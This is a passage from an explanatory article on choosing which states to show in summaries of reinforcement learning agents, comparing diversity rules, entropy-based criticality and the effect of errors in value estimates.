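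Amir and Amir describe DIV in words instead of pseudocode, and they don't specify whether the most similar state in the summary must be the selected state of a clip or can also be one of the 39 others around it. If it can be one of the others, its score may be very low. A new state with a score of 5 could then replace a clip with a score of 10 because the new state resembles an uneventful moment near the start of that clip. Comparing the new state's score with the clip's stored score would avoid this.

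### Measuring the variety of the whole set

Another way to decide on a replacement is to look at all the clips together. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this for several kinds of notable state, such as those the agent visits most often or those with a lower value than any state that could follow. When a new clip arrives and the summary is full, there are k + 1 candidates. The method keeps the k clips with the highest value of:

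largest distance between any two clips × smallest distance between any two clips

Distances range from 0 to 1. Suppose that A and B are 0.9 apart, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.8. A two-clip summary has only one distance, which is both the largest and the smallest, so the rule keeps A and B, the pair furthest apart, and rejects C despite its score of 12.

The formula contains no importance scores. The method uses importance earlier, when it chooses candidates by preferring the most extreme examples of each kind of state. The formula therefore works well when all the candidates are worth showing, but it could discard the most serious moment in a recording if that moment looked fairly ordinary.

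### Sorting the recording and skipping similar states

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, summarized agents that played the Atari version of Pac-Man. These agents used deep neural networks, which are slower to run, so the researchers instead recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play and selected the states afterwards. Each recording lasts about 22 minutes at the speed they showed the game to viewers.

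They ranked the recorded states by importance, measured as the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Starting with the most important, they added each state to the summary unless it was too similar to a state already there, including the states shown around each selected one. Each of the five clips showed a selected state with the ten states before it and the ten after it, and lasted just under three seconds.

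To decide what counted as too similar, Huber and colleagues picked 1,000 states at random from the recording and calculated the distance between every pair. They set the threshold so that 3% of the pairs were closer together than it. They chose 3% by trial and error, and when they manually checked a sample of states, they found no obvious duplicate clips for any of the agents.

In the earlier example, this method would consider C first, then A, D and B. Suppose only A and D are closer than the threshold. With two places, the summary would consist of C and A, the same pair as under the basic rule. With three, it would skip D and add B. Like DIV, the method rejects the duplicate, but it keeps A, which DIV drops when C arrives.

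Sorting first also solves the problem of rising importance, because the method considers the peak before the states that lead up to it. Unlike DIV, the method guarantees that any two selected states are at least the threshold distance apart.

One disadvantage is that the whole recording must be available. It contains 10,000 states, each consisting of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

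A threshold also excludes a state that is only slightly too similar to one already chosen, even if the two are almost equally important. The next state that is different enough may rank much lower in importance. The manual check could reveal duplicates that the threshold had let through, but it wasn't designed to find important scenes that the threshold had wrongly excluded.

A percentile works for any unit of distance, but it makes the threshold depend on the recording. If an agent spends most of its time in one corner of the maze, its states will tend to be close together, and the 3% threshold will be small. Two clips that count as different for this agent might count as duplicates for one that explores the whole maze. Someone comparing the two agents' summaries could then overestimate how varied the first agent's behaviour is.

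### Grouping critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, divided the most important states into groups. They trained neural networks to steer a car on a simulated motorway and recorded 10,000 steps of driving by each network. To calculate the mean in the best-mean gap, they divided the range of steering movements into 200 actions. They then took the 10% of states with the largest gap.

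This left 1,000 states, which they sorted into ten groups with a method called k-means++. It picks ten starting centres among the states in a way that tends to spread them out. It then assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Huang and colleagues then showed viewers the most critical state from each group.

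The 10% cut-off sets a minimum level of importance, so a state from outside the top 1,000 can't be added for variety. Under DIV, by contrast, a clip with a very low score can stay in the summary if nothing similar replaces it. The drawback of the cut-off is that a whole kind of situation can be missing if it never reaches the top 10%, which is likely when one very dangerous situation accounts for most of those states.

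The number of groups is also fixed in advance. If the car meets only four kinds of critical situation, k-means still makes ten groups, so some of the states shown will be near-copies. If the car meets twenty kinds, some groups will combine several of them, and the viewer will see only the most critical state from each group. A rare situation is especially likely to end up in a larger group, because k-means is designed to keep states close to their centres on average, and a few outlying states have little effect on that average.

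Choosing the most critical state from each group doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between the chosen states either, because two neighbouring groups could each have their most critical state near their shared border.

### What counts as different

All of these methods need a way to measure how similar two states are, and the choice can matter as much as the rule for replacing clips. For DIV, Amir and Amir suggest Euclidean distance when a list of numbers, or features, describes each state. For two states x and y, it is:

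d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

The result depends on the units. Suppose the features of a driving state are speed in kilometres per hour and lane number. Two cars at the same speed in lanes 1 and 3 are 2 apart, while two cars in the same lane at 100 and 110 km/h are 10 apart. A method using these features would give a small difference in speed five times as much weight as a difference of two lanes. Rescaling the features can fix this, but someone has to decide how many kilometres per hour count as one lane.

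Huber and colleagues calculated Euclidean distance directly from the pixels, which avoids having to choose features. But the size of a change on the screen is a poor guide to how much it matters in the game. Consider three moments in Pac-Man:

- A dangerous ghost is next to Pac-Man in the top left corner.
- The same ghost is in the same place, but Pac-Man has just eaten a power pellet and can eat it.
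- A dangerous ghost is next to Pac-Man in the bottom right corner.

A viewer would probably want to see one clip of Pac-Man in danger and one where he has a chance to eat the ghost. But the two moments in the top left corner have nearly identical pixels apart from the shade of the ghost, while the two dangerous moments differ wherever Pac-Man and the ghost appear. A method that compares pixels could therefore show the same danger in two corners and leave out the chance to eat the ghost.

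Pixel distance also stops growing once an object has moved by more than its own width. The old and new positions then no longer overlap, so moving the object further across a plain background doesn't increase the number of pixels that differ.

Huang and colleagues instead compared states by the output of the network's last hidden layer, just before the network produces its decision. Two states then count as similar if the network processes them similarly. This should separate fleeing from chasing in the Pac-Man example, because the two call for opposite moves, and it may ignore on-screen details that don't affect the decision.

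However, this measure inherits the network's mistakes. Suppose a self-driving car's network can't distinguish a pedestrian on a crossing from an empty crossing. The two situations would tend to end up in the same group, so the viewer would see only one of them, even though seeing both side by side would reveal the fault most clearly. Distance in pixels or in human-chosen features doesn't have this weakness.

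The difference between clips can also be measured by how far apart they are in time, an option that *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* mentions alongside visual difference. Time is easy to calculate and spreads the clips across the recording. But two identical ghost chases an hour apart would count as very different, so it is better at preventing overlapping clips than repetitive ones.

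### Newer ways of grouping states

Researchers still use the 2018 algorithm as a baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on summarising policies in text, restates both versions and compares against HIGHLIGHTS summaries in its study with people. Newer methods don't always add variety. For example, Clifford F and colleagues rank whole runs without checking for similarity, so their top five could be nearly identical.

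*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) uses k-means to group states by the answers to questions about them, such as whether a ghost is nearby. To describe a group in words, it counts how often each combination of answers occurs in the group, keeps the most common combinations until they cover a set share of the states, and reports only the answers common to all of those combinations.

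Suppose a group has 100 states and the required share is 80%. In 60 of them, a ghost is near, a power pellet is near and Pac-Man is in a corner. In another 25, the ghost and the pellet are near but Pac-Man isn't in a corner. These two combinations cover 85 states, so the description would be that a ghost and a power pellet are near. The other 15 states don't affect it. The description reflects what is typical of the group, which is almost the opposite of showing the group's most critical state. The statements make it easy to see why two states count as similar, but the method can't detect a difference that none of them captures.

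*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups parts of a run by what the agent is doing. It links the recorded behaviour in a graph, then uses spectral clustering to divide the graph into parts with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, the groups included crossing lava, exploring near a wall and approaching the goal. Consecutive actions can fall into different groups when the agent switches behaviour. A summary could show the state with the highest importance score from each behaviour.

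Grouping by behaviour could also help with a limitation of comparing single states. Two clips can start from almost the same position next to a ghost, but Pac-Man escapes in one and gets caught in the other. DIV would tend to keep only the clip with the higher score, and the 3% threshold would probably exclude one of them. Amir and Amir suggest measuring diversity over complete clips instead, which would capture the difference in outcome.

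## When does low policy entropy mark a critical state?

Low policy entropy marks a critical state only if the agent acts randomly where its choice makes little difference. A strong preference for one action then suggests that the choice matters. Training rarely produces such an agent unless it rewards randomness. Even then, low entropy identifies states with few good actions, which aren't always the states where a mistake would lose the most reward.

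### The entropy criterion

Huang and colleagues describe critical states as those in which a policy greatly prefers a small set of actions to all the others. Their rule compares the policy's entropy with a threshold t:

s is critical if H(s) < t

With four actions, the highest possible entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture, as it gives the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to about 1.65 actions, and a state's entropy can fall below it only if the agent takes one action more than 60% of the time.

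The rule needs only the action probabilities, so it also works for agents that never estimate action values.

### Why training has to reward randomness

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only reward. On the open floor, where the delivery robot's action values are 10, 9.8, 9.8 and 9.5, it gets the most reward by taking the first action every time. Training therefore pushes that action's probability towards 1, although every other action is worth at most 0.5 less. Huang and colleagues point out that the resulting policy can be essentially deterministic, in which case every state counts as critical. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes an extreme form of this, "policy collapse", in which an agent rapidly learns to put all its probability on one action and stops trying the others.

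Maximum-entropy training counters this by paying the agent for randomness. The agent maximises:

expected value of Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + τH(sₜ))

The temperature, τ, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. At temperature 1, a robot that takes all four actions equally often on the open floor gets an average value of 9.78 plus an entropy bonus of 1.39, or about 11.16, compared with 10 for always taking the best action. At the narrow door, one action is worth 10 and the other three are worth 0. Choosing evenly among the four would bring only 2.5 + 1.39 = 3.89, so the robot does better to take the good action nearly every time.

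Huang and colleagues trained their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, a maximum-entropy method that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. A critic network estimates action values, including future entropy bonuses. An actor network outputs the action probabilities, and each update moves them towards the best trade-off between value and entropy.

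### From action values to entropy

The best trade-off in a single state has an exact formula. For any policy, the average action value plus τ times the entropy equals:

τ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) − τD

D measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the following ones, and is zero only if they match:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The first term is the same for every policy, so these probabilities are the best possible. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) give the same solution in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*. The action values here include the entropy bonuses the agent expects to collect later. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) distinguishes this solution from Boltzmann exploration, which applies the same exponential to ordinary action values. The robot example assumes that the listed values already include any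 bonuses.

Adding the same number to every action value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences matter. Let Δₐ be the best action's value minus the value of action a. Then:

π(a | s) = exp(−Δₐ/τ) / Z, where Z = Σₐ exp(−Δₐ/τ)

H(s) = ln Z + (1/τ) Σₐ π(a | s) Δₐ

Entropy therefore depends only on the differences between action values divided by the temperature. At the stair edge, where the values are 10, 10, 9 and −90, the differences from the highest value are 0, 0, 1 and 100. With τ = 1, Z is 1 + 1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2.368, and its logarithm is 0.862. The robot takes the third action 15.5% of the time, which adds 0.155. The fatal action is so improbable that its difference of 100 adds almost nothing, so the entropy is 1.02.

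The table gives the results for all four states, with entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| State | Best-worst gap | Action probabilities | Entropy | Equivalent number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.5 | 31%, 25%, 25%, 19% | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| Stair edge | 100 | 42%, 42%, 16%, almost 0 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| Narrow door | 10 | 99.99%, the rest almost 0 | 0.0015 | 1.0 |
| Already falling | 0 | 25% each | 1.39 | 4.0 |

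An entropy threshold of 0.5 selects the narrow door and misses the stair edge, which has by far the largest best-worst gap. If the fall were less serious, so that the worst action at the stair edge were worth 0 instead of −90, the gap would drop from 100 to 10, but the entropy would only rise from 1.0174 to 1.0176.

The stair edge fails the test because it has two equally good actions. When two actions tie for best, neither can have a probability above one half, so the entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 therefore excludes such a state, however terrible its other actions are. The same threshold selects a charging dock with action values of 10, 6, 6 and 6, because the entropy there is 0.26, even though the worst action is only 4 below the best.

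Entropy measures how few good actions a state has, and the best-worst gap measures how bad its worst action is. Both criteria mark a state as critical when it has few good actions and a very bad worst action. If three of the four actions at the stair edge led down the stairs, the entropy would be near zero and the gap would still be 100.

One reason to prefer the ranking by entropy is that a clip of the door could reveal more about how precisely the robot acts. There is only one way through the door, whereas the robot would choose to go down the stairs less than once in 10⁴³ visits. But that probability comes from the robot's own value estimates. A viewer who wants to know whether those estimates are right about stairs needs to see the stair edge, which the entropy criterion would leave out.

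### Thresholds for different sets of actions

The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of actions, so a fixed threshold can have very different effects in different states. If the robot has two actions in a corridor and 20 at a large junction, the maximum is 0.69 in the corridor and 3.00 at the junction. With a threshold of 1, every corridor state would count as critical, even if the robot chose between its two actions with equal probability. Dividing the entropy by its maximum puts both states on a scale from 0 to 1.

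Mohammadpour and colleagues studied how this difference affects training. States with more actions offer a larger entropy bonus, so the agent learns to favour them. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a direct route and a route that later splits into n branches. Every route earns the same reward, but the agent takes the direct one with a probability of only 1/(n + 1). With nine branches, that probability is a tenth, and the policy's entropy at the first fork would be 0.33 instead of the 0.69 of an even choice. A threshold of 0.5 would then mark the fork as critical, although the choice does not affect the reward.

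Actions such as steering angles can take any value in a range. The policy then has a probability density instead of a list of probabilities, and its entropy is an integral:

H(s) = −∫ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) da

If a policy over continuous actions spreads them evenly over a range of width w, its entropy is ln w. This is 0.69 for a width of 2, zero for a width of 1 and −1.61 for a width of 0.2. Unlike with discrete actions, zero entropy doesn't mean the policy is certain of its action, and entropy has no lower limit.

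The width, and therefore the entropy, also depends on the unit. A policy that spreads its steering evenly over 10 degrees has an entropy of 2.30 if the software measures angles in degrees. In radians, the same range is 0.175 wide and the entropy is −1.75. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of an action between −0.005 and 0.005, where no policy can have an entropy above −4.6 nats.

Changing the unit shifts every entropy in a recording by the same amount, so a threshold from one task can't be applied to another without checking the units. The shift doesn't change how the states rank, so taking the 10% with the lowest entropy avoids the problem. However, this method always labels 10% of states critical, whether or not the task is dangerous.

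The general level of entropy also depends on how the agent was trained. Haarnoja and colleagues adjust the temperature automatically until the average entropy over the states the agent visits matches a target. Two agents with the same target could end up with similar average entropies even if one drives on an empty road and the other in heavy traffic. The target itself is a design choice:

- *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses a target of −1.8 for an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines.
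- *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target as training goes on, which makes the policy less random.

If the target entropy falls during training, a fixed threshold would tend to select more states over time, even if the stakes in each state stayed the same.

Low entropy can also result from the shape of the policy. Many agents with continuous actions draw each action from a single bell curve. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, a narrow bell curve can cover only one of these options, so the entropy would be low even though the car has a good alternative. Huang and colleagues used a mixture of four bell curves, which can cover several options.

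### Action clipping

Huang and colleagues preferred the best-mean gap to entropy for their driving study because they found it more reliable in practice. They explain that a policy may learn to exploit features of its environment, such as action clipping, to raise its entropy.

Clipping replaces any action outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. In the driving simulator, a steering change has to be between −1 and 1. If the car has to steer as hard as possible to the left, an agent could spread its choices evenly between −9 and −1, and the simulator would turn every one of them into −1. The policy's entropy would be ln 8, or 2.08, which is higher than the 0.69 for steering uniformly at random within the permitted range. The agent would receive a large bonus for randomness that has no effect, and the entropy criterion would miss a state in which the car has only one good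 option.

Using the gap between action values avoids this error, because the critic can still give steering left a much higher value than steering right. Huang and colleagues mention the problem from experience but don't report how many states it affected.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) describes a way to keep actions within their limits without clipping. It passes each number u that the policy draws through the function tanh, which squeezes it into the range between −1 and 1, and then corrects the density for the squeezing:

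ln π(a | s) = ln μ(u | s) − ln(1 − tanh²(u))

Here μ is the density before squeezing. In the steering example, numbers between −9 and −1 become actions between −1 and −0.76, most of them extremely close to −1. After the correction, the entropy is about −6.6 instead of 2.08, so the state counts as having very few good actions. The entropy criterion for continuous actions should therefore use the entropy of the actions that the simulator carries out.

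### When the entropy bonus hides what is at stake

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a more basic problem. Some tasks require very precise actions at a series of critical states. If the agent makes a mistake, it can end up in a state where every action is equally bad, as the falling robot does. It loses nothing by acting randomly there, so it collects the full entropy bonus.

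Zhang and colleagues built a small example with actions between −1 and 1. In the first state, any action below zero leads to a good state and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 bring a reward of 1, and all others bring −20. In the bad state, every action brings −1. An agent that maximizes only reward should go to the good state.

At temperature 1, the bonus reverses this preference. Leaving out the slight discount, the two states are worth:

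- **Good state:** 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61, because the agent has to stay within a range of width 0.2.
- **Bad state:** −1 + ln 2 = −0.31, because it can use the whole range of width 2.

The best policy under the maximum-entropy objective therefore goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. Its entropy in the first state is 0.68, almost the maximum of 0.69, so the entropy criterion would rank this state among the least critical. Yet the choice there decides whether the agent can earn 1 or is certain to get −1. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on this task with Soft Actor-Critic, its actions centred on the wrong half of the range. An agent trained with PPO, a common method that doesn't build entropy into the values it maximises, learned to go to the good state.

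Similar effects occurred in simulated control tasks. In one, a car has to follow a path at high speed. When the car was about to leave the path, action values computed without the entropy bonus were high for only a small range of actions. With the bonus, the highest-valued action took the car further off course. Soft Actor-Critic did worse than PPO in this task, in flying a quadrotor and in controlling a four-legged robot, but better in three other tasks, where the extra exploration helped.

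Zhang and colleagues then trained a second set of action values without the bonus and used these wherever the two sets differed greatly, which mostly corrected the behaviour of the car and the quadrotor. They don't propose this as a practical training method, because comparing values across all actions is unrealistic when an action has many dimensions. For summaries, their results suggest calculating gaps from action values trained without the bonus. States where the two sets differ greatly could also be worth showing.

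Zhang and colleagues also observe that most recent robot controllers still combine imitation learning with methods such as PPO. Anyone using entropy to summarise one of these agents would first have to check that it acts more randomly where less is at stake.

### Summaries without action values

Entropy is most useful for agents that output action probabilities but no action values. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) used it for an agent that moved through a grid of four connected rooms. They trained the agent with A2C, which learns a policy directly. Some viewers saw the run containing each of the ten recorded states with the lowest entropy. Others saw ten random runs, or ten runs that began after a separate program had steered the agent to an unusual place.

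The viewers then saw the agent start in a room where it usually failed, and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. Those who had seen the low-entropy runs were right 14.6% of the time, compared with 4% for random runs and 36.4% for runs from unusual places. Guessing would have given 33.3%. In a second task, viewers predicted whether the agent would succeed. The three groups scored between 63% and 69% and did not differ significantly.

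The first task had only ten people in each group, and its result is better evidence about the recordings than about entropy. All the low-entropy runs started in the room where the agent had trained, so none showed it in trouble elsewhere. Frost and colleagues noticed that many viewers assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. One of the two wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, so this assumption could explain why people did worse than chance.

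*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses policy entropy to help choose where a comparison should begin. It explains a reward function learned from demonstrations of a rescuer in a burning building. Each explanation shows two short paths from the same state and the average reward for each. A weighted score with six parts determines which pairs to use, and one part favours starting states where the policy has low entropy. The printed formula for this part has the wrong sign, so maximising it as written would favour states where the policy is most random.

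Wehner and colleagues generated explanations with 30 different sets of weights and trained neural networks to predict rewards from the explanations. Giving more weight to low entropy correlated moderately with better predictions, but the size of the difference in reward between the two paths in an explanation had the strongest correlation. They didn't test the explanations on people, and they used only one reward function in one environment.

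A more recent use is the low-entropy factor that Clifford F and colleagues tested in 2025, though they combined it with action values.

Action probabilities can also be used without calculating entropy. If a policy follows the exponential formula, then:

τ × (ln of the highest probability − ln of the lowest) = best-worst gap

This is close to what Bastani and colleagues did when they replaced missing action values with log probabilities. At the stair edge, it would recover the full gap of 100. But the result depends on the probability of an action that the agent almost never takes, so the agent has had little experience to learn that probability from. Entropy is less sensitive to such errors because it gives very unlikely actions almost no weight, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect the danger.

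### Showing the most random states instead

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* treats both low-entropy and high-entropy states as worth showing. Low-entropy states are "certain executions", which indicate what the agent has learned well. High-entropy states are "uncertain executions", where the agent may need help or more training. For example, an agent that controls a group of fighters might choose more evenly among its actions when it meets a larger enemy force than it met in training.

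The method divides entropy by its maximum and estimates the action probabilities by counting what the agent did each time it visited a state. If the counts include training, they also reflect what was hard to learn. Suppose an agent visits a state 100 times. It tries each of four actions 15 times, then settles on one for the remaining 40 visits. The counts are 55, 15, 15 and 15, which give a score of 0.85 out of 1, although the agent now always takes the same action in that state. The score is useful for studying how the agent learned, but misleading as a description of how it acts now.

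High entropy, like the near-equal action values of Clouse's learner, can mean either that the choice does not matter or that the agent has not yet learned that it does. If the robot met an unfamiliar obstacle and gave all four actions a value of 5, its entropy would be 1.39, the same as when it is falling, even if one of the actions would wreck it. A summary of the highest-entropy states could therefore consist mainly of harmless moments on open floor. Visit counts can help separate the two cases, since high entropy in a rarely visited state is more likely to come from inexperience.

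Low-entropy clips help someone check which decisions the agent treats as important and whether it gets them right, while high-entropy clips help a developer decide where to add training or a supervisor learn when to step in. Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose policy doesn't treat a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk as critical. Someone watching the car's low-entropy clips would have to notice that this scene is missing. The high-entropy clips could include it, but probably among many clips of empty road.

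## What happens when the agent's value estimates are wrong?

Wrong value estimates can put harmless states into a summary and keep dangerous ones out. If an agent has hardly ever tried an action, its estimate of that action's value may be far too low, which makes an ordinary state look critical. Small random errors matter too, because a rule that picks the states with the largest gaps also tends to pick those with the largest errors. If the agent never learned that a state is dangerous, its action values there will be nearly equal, so the gap will be small. Researchers have tested importance scores by making agents act at random and measuring how much reward they lose.

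### Actions that the agent has hardly tried

Basic Q-learning updates only the value of the action the agent has just taken. Suppose the delivery robot's values all started at 0, and it has a fifth action, spinning on the spot, that it has never tried. On the open floor, the values of the other four actions have risen to between 9.5 and 10, but spinning still has a value of 0. The best-worst gap is therefore 10, the same as at the narrow door, even if spinning would do no harm.

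An error can also make the gap too small. If the robot has never gone down the stairs, its estimate for that action may still be 0 instead of −90. The gap at the stair edge would then be 10 instead of 100.

Neural networks have a similar problem. Huber and colleagues trained agents to play the Atari version of Pac-Man using a deep Q-network, which takes in the screen image and outputs one value per action. Its last layer has separate weights for each action, so the weights for an action the agent rarely tries get few direct corrections. The original HIGHLIGHTS agents had at most four actions and shared one set of seven weights across them, so experience with one action also changed the values of the others. This may be one reason the best-worst gap worked better for those agents.

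The Atari agents had nine actions: the four directions, the four diagonals and doing nothing. Huber and colleagues found that the best-worst gap didn't carry over well to this version of the game. They suspected that the agents ignored some actions because many actions overlap, as when left and up-left have the same effect. They counted how often each agent chose each action and found that two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. They concluded that some action values were based on little experience and could be arbitrarily low, which would make the worst value uninformative, so they switched to the best-second gap.

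These counts are indirect evidence, since a good agent also avoids actions that really are bad. Comparing the lowest action values with the rewards those actions actually lead to would have been a more direct test.

Overlapping actions also distort the best-second gap, even though it ignores the lowest value. Suppose a ghost approaches Pac-Man from the right in a horizontal corridor. Left, up-left and down-left all lead to safety and are worth 50, while the three moves to the right lead into the ghost and are worth 0. The best-second gap is zero, as it is at the stair edge, although a wrong move would be fatal.

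Errors in the value estimates can hide this weakness. If the agent has neglected the two diagonal moves, it may value them at only 42 and 40. The best-second gap is then 8, and the state might get into the summary. With more training, the three values would converge and the state would drop out again, although the ghost would be just as dangerous.

One solution would be to treat actions with the same effect as a single action before calculating the gap. In the corridor, the second-best option would then be something other than escaping to the left. This requires the rules of the game or a simulator that can try each action.

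The best-mean gap is a simpler compromise. If one of nine values is 90 too low, the best-worst gap can be 90 too high, but the best-mean gap is only 10 too high. But it also gives less weight to a single action that really is disastrous.

### Picking the largest gaps also picks the largest errors

Errors affect the gap even when the agent has tried every action many times. Suppose all the actions in a state are equally good, so the correct gap is zero. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the highest estimate will still be above the lowest. The table gives the average size of each gap in this case.

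| Number of actions | Best-worst gap | Best-mean gap | Best-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06s | 1.03s | 0.73s |
| 9 | 2.97s | 1.49s | 0.55s |
| 18 | 3.64s | 1.82s | 0.47s |

When nine actions are equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates still averages almost three standard deviations of the estimation error. The gap between the highest and second-highest is much smaller and shrinks as the number of actions grows. This is another reason, besides the neglected actions, for Huber and colleagues' switch to the best-second gap.

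Errors in the value estimates differ from state to state, so they can change which states have the largest gaps, and a summary shows only those states. Adding the same amount to every gap wouldn't change the ranking. If 10,000 states each had nine equally good actions, and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the largest estimated gap between the best and worst actions would typically be between 6s and 7s. A state in which one action really is worse than the others by 4s would have an estimated gap of about 5.4s on average, so it would usually rank below at least one state where all actions are equally good.

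A real recording has fewer independent errors than this, because the agent sees almost the same thing from one step to the next. But errors are often larger in unfamiliar states, which gives those states a better chance of being ranked highest. Methods that add variety may favour them further, since unfamiliar states also tend to look different from the rest.

A simple formula shows how much of a high score is likely to be real. Suppose that real gaps vary between states with standard deviation σ, that the errors in the gaps average zero with standard deviation e, and that both are normally distributed. Then:

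expected real gap = average gap + σ²/(σ² + e²) × (estimated gap − average gap)

If σ and e are equal, half of the difference between a state's estimated gap and the average gap is, on average, error. In a recording with an average gap of 10, a state with an estimated gap of 50 would have an expected real gap of 30.

A second network trained on separate experience can help check for such errors. The first network selects a state and identifies its best and worst actions, and the second estimates the difference between their values. If all the actions are equally good and the two networks' errors are independent, the second network's estimated difference will average zero. This check can't detect mistakes that both networks share.

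### Training methods that change the gaps

Q-learning also takes a maximum over uncertain estimates whenever it updates a value, because the update uses the highest action value in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the resulting overestimation. If m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the update's target is too high on average by:

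γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The overestimate is 0.6γε for four actions and 0.8γε for nine. Its size depends on where an action leads, so it can change the gaps between action values in a state. The gaps would stay the same if training overestimated every action value in the state by the same amount.

Suppose the robot has two equally good actions. One leads to a familiar corridor, where the errors in its action values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other leads to an unfamiliar room, where the standard deviation is 2. With four actions available in each place and normally distributed errors, the overestimates are about 0.5 for the corridor and 2.1 for the room. With little discounting, this creates a gap of roughly 1.5 between the estimated values of the two actions.

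*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) reduced this overestimation in Atari agents by choosing the best next action with one network and estimating its value with another. Two agents could therefore play similarly but have different action-value gaps because only one was trained with this correction.

Some training methods widen the gaps on purpose. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, wanted to make an agent's choice of action less sensitive to small errors in its values. One of the methods they studied, advantage learning, subtracts a penalty from the usual target for each action:

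new target = usual target − α(maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the penalty. The best action has no penalty, so its value doesn't change. For any other action, if there are no estimation errors, the values settle when:

learned gap to the best action = correct gap / (1 − α)

With α = 0.9, every gap is ten times as large, but the agent still prefers the same actions. A summary of this agent alone would contain the same states as before. However, a fixed threshold for critical states would select many more states, and the agent's scores could no longer be compared with those of an agent trained in the usual way.

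Conservative Q-learning can also change the ranking. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out new actions. Training lowers the values of rarely recorded actions relative to those of common ones, so that the agent doesn't rely on optimistic guesses.

For example, if robots in the recordings always kept to the right in one corridor but used both sides of another, training would lower the estimated value of keeping left in the first corridor, even if keeping left is safe there. The first corridor would then have the larger gap only because of what the recordings contained. Lowering the values of unrecorded actions helps the agent act safely, but it makes the gap a less reliable measure of how much the choice of action matters.

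### Dangers that the agent hasn't learned

A robot trained only in buildings without stairs may assign a value of about 10 to each of its four actions at the edge of a staircase. The gap is then close to zero, so a summary based on gaps leaves out the state a person most needs to see. The entropy criterion would leave it out for the same reason.

The summary could leave out the stairs even if the robot falls down them during the recording. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the values the agent estimates before it acts and doesn't use the rewards it receives afterwards. A simple addition would be to show the moments when the outcome was much worse than the agent expected, using the same difference that drives Q-learning:

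r + γV(s′) − V(s)

With γ close to 1, a robot that expected a return of 10 and fell into a state worth −90 would have a difference of about −100. But the method works only if the robot's value estimate for the new state is also realistic. If the robot hadn't yet learned that falling is bad, the large negative difference would appear only when it received the penalty. The method would also miss every danger that the robot avoided by luck.

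Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents might fail to recognise states that people consider important. Their experiment used three agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Viewers significantly preferred the HIGHLIGHTS summaries to the baselines only for the agent trained for 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the other two agents' less accurate value estimates may have made their summaries less useful. They also point out that weak agents have fewer skills to show, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

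Amir and Amir proposed combining the importance scores of several agents to reduce dependence on one agent's value estimates. They left this for future work, including how to combine the scores.

Averaging the agents' gaps would not remove the inflation caused by random errors. With nine equally good actions, the average gap of four agents would still be about 2.97s. If the agents' errors are independent, averaging their action values before computing the gap would halve the errors and reduce the gap to about 1.5s. Averaging action values makes sense only if the agents have similar policies and use the same rewards, since an action value also depends on what the agent does later.

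Averaging can also lower the score of an important state. Suppose three robots value every action at the stair edge at 10, while a fourth has learned the correct values, which have a gap of 100. Averaging either the gaps or the action values gives a score of 25. Using the highest of the four gaps would keep the score at 100, but it would also let one robot's error put a harmless state into the summary. If none of the four robots had ever trained near stairs, neither method would help.

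### Measuring what random actions cost

An agent's own values can't show whether it has misjudged a state. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compared quick importance scores with a measured loss of reward. They define the true criticality of time t, for n random actions, as:

c(t, n) = expected return under the agent's policy − expected return if the agent takes n random actions first

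Each random action is equally likely to be any of the available actions, including the one the agent would have chosen. After n steps, the agent returns to its normal policy.

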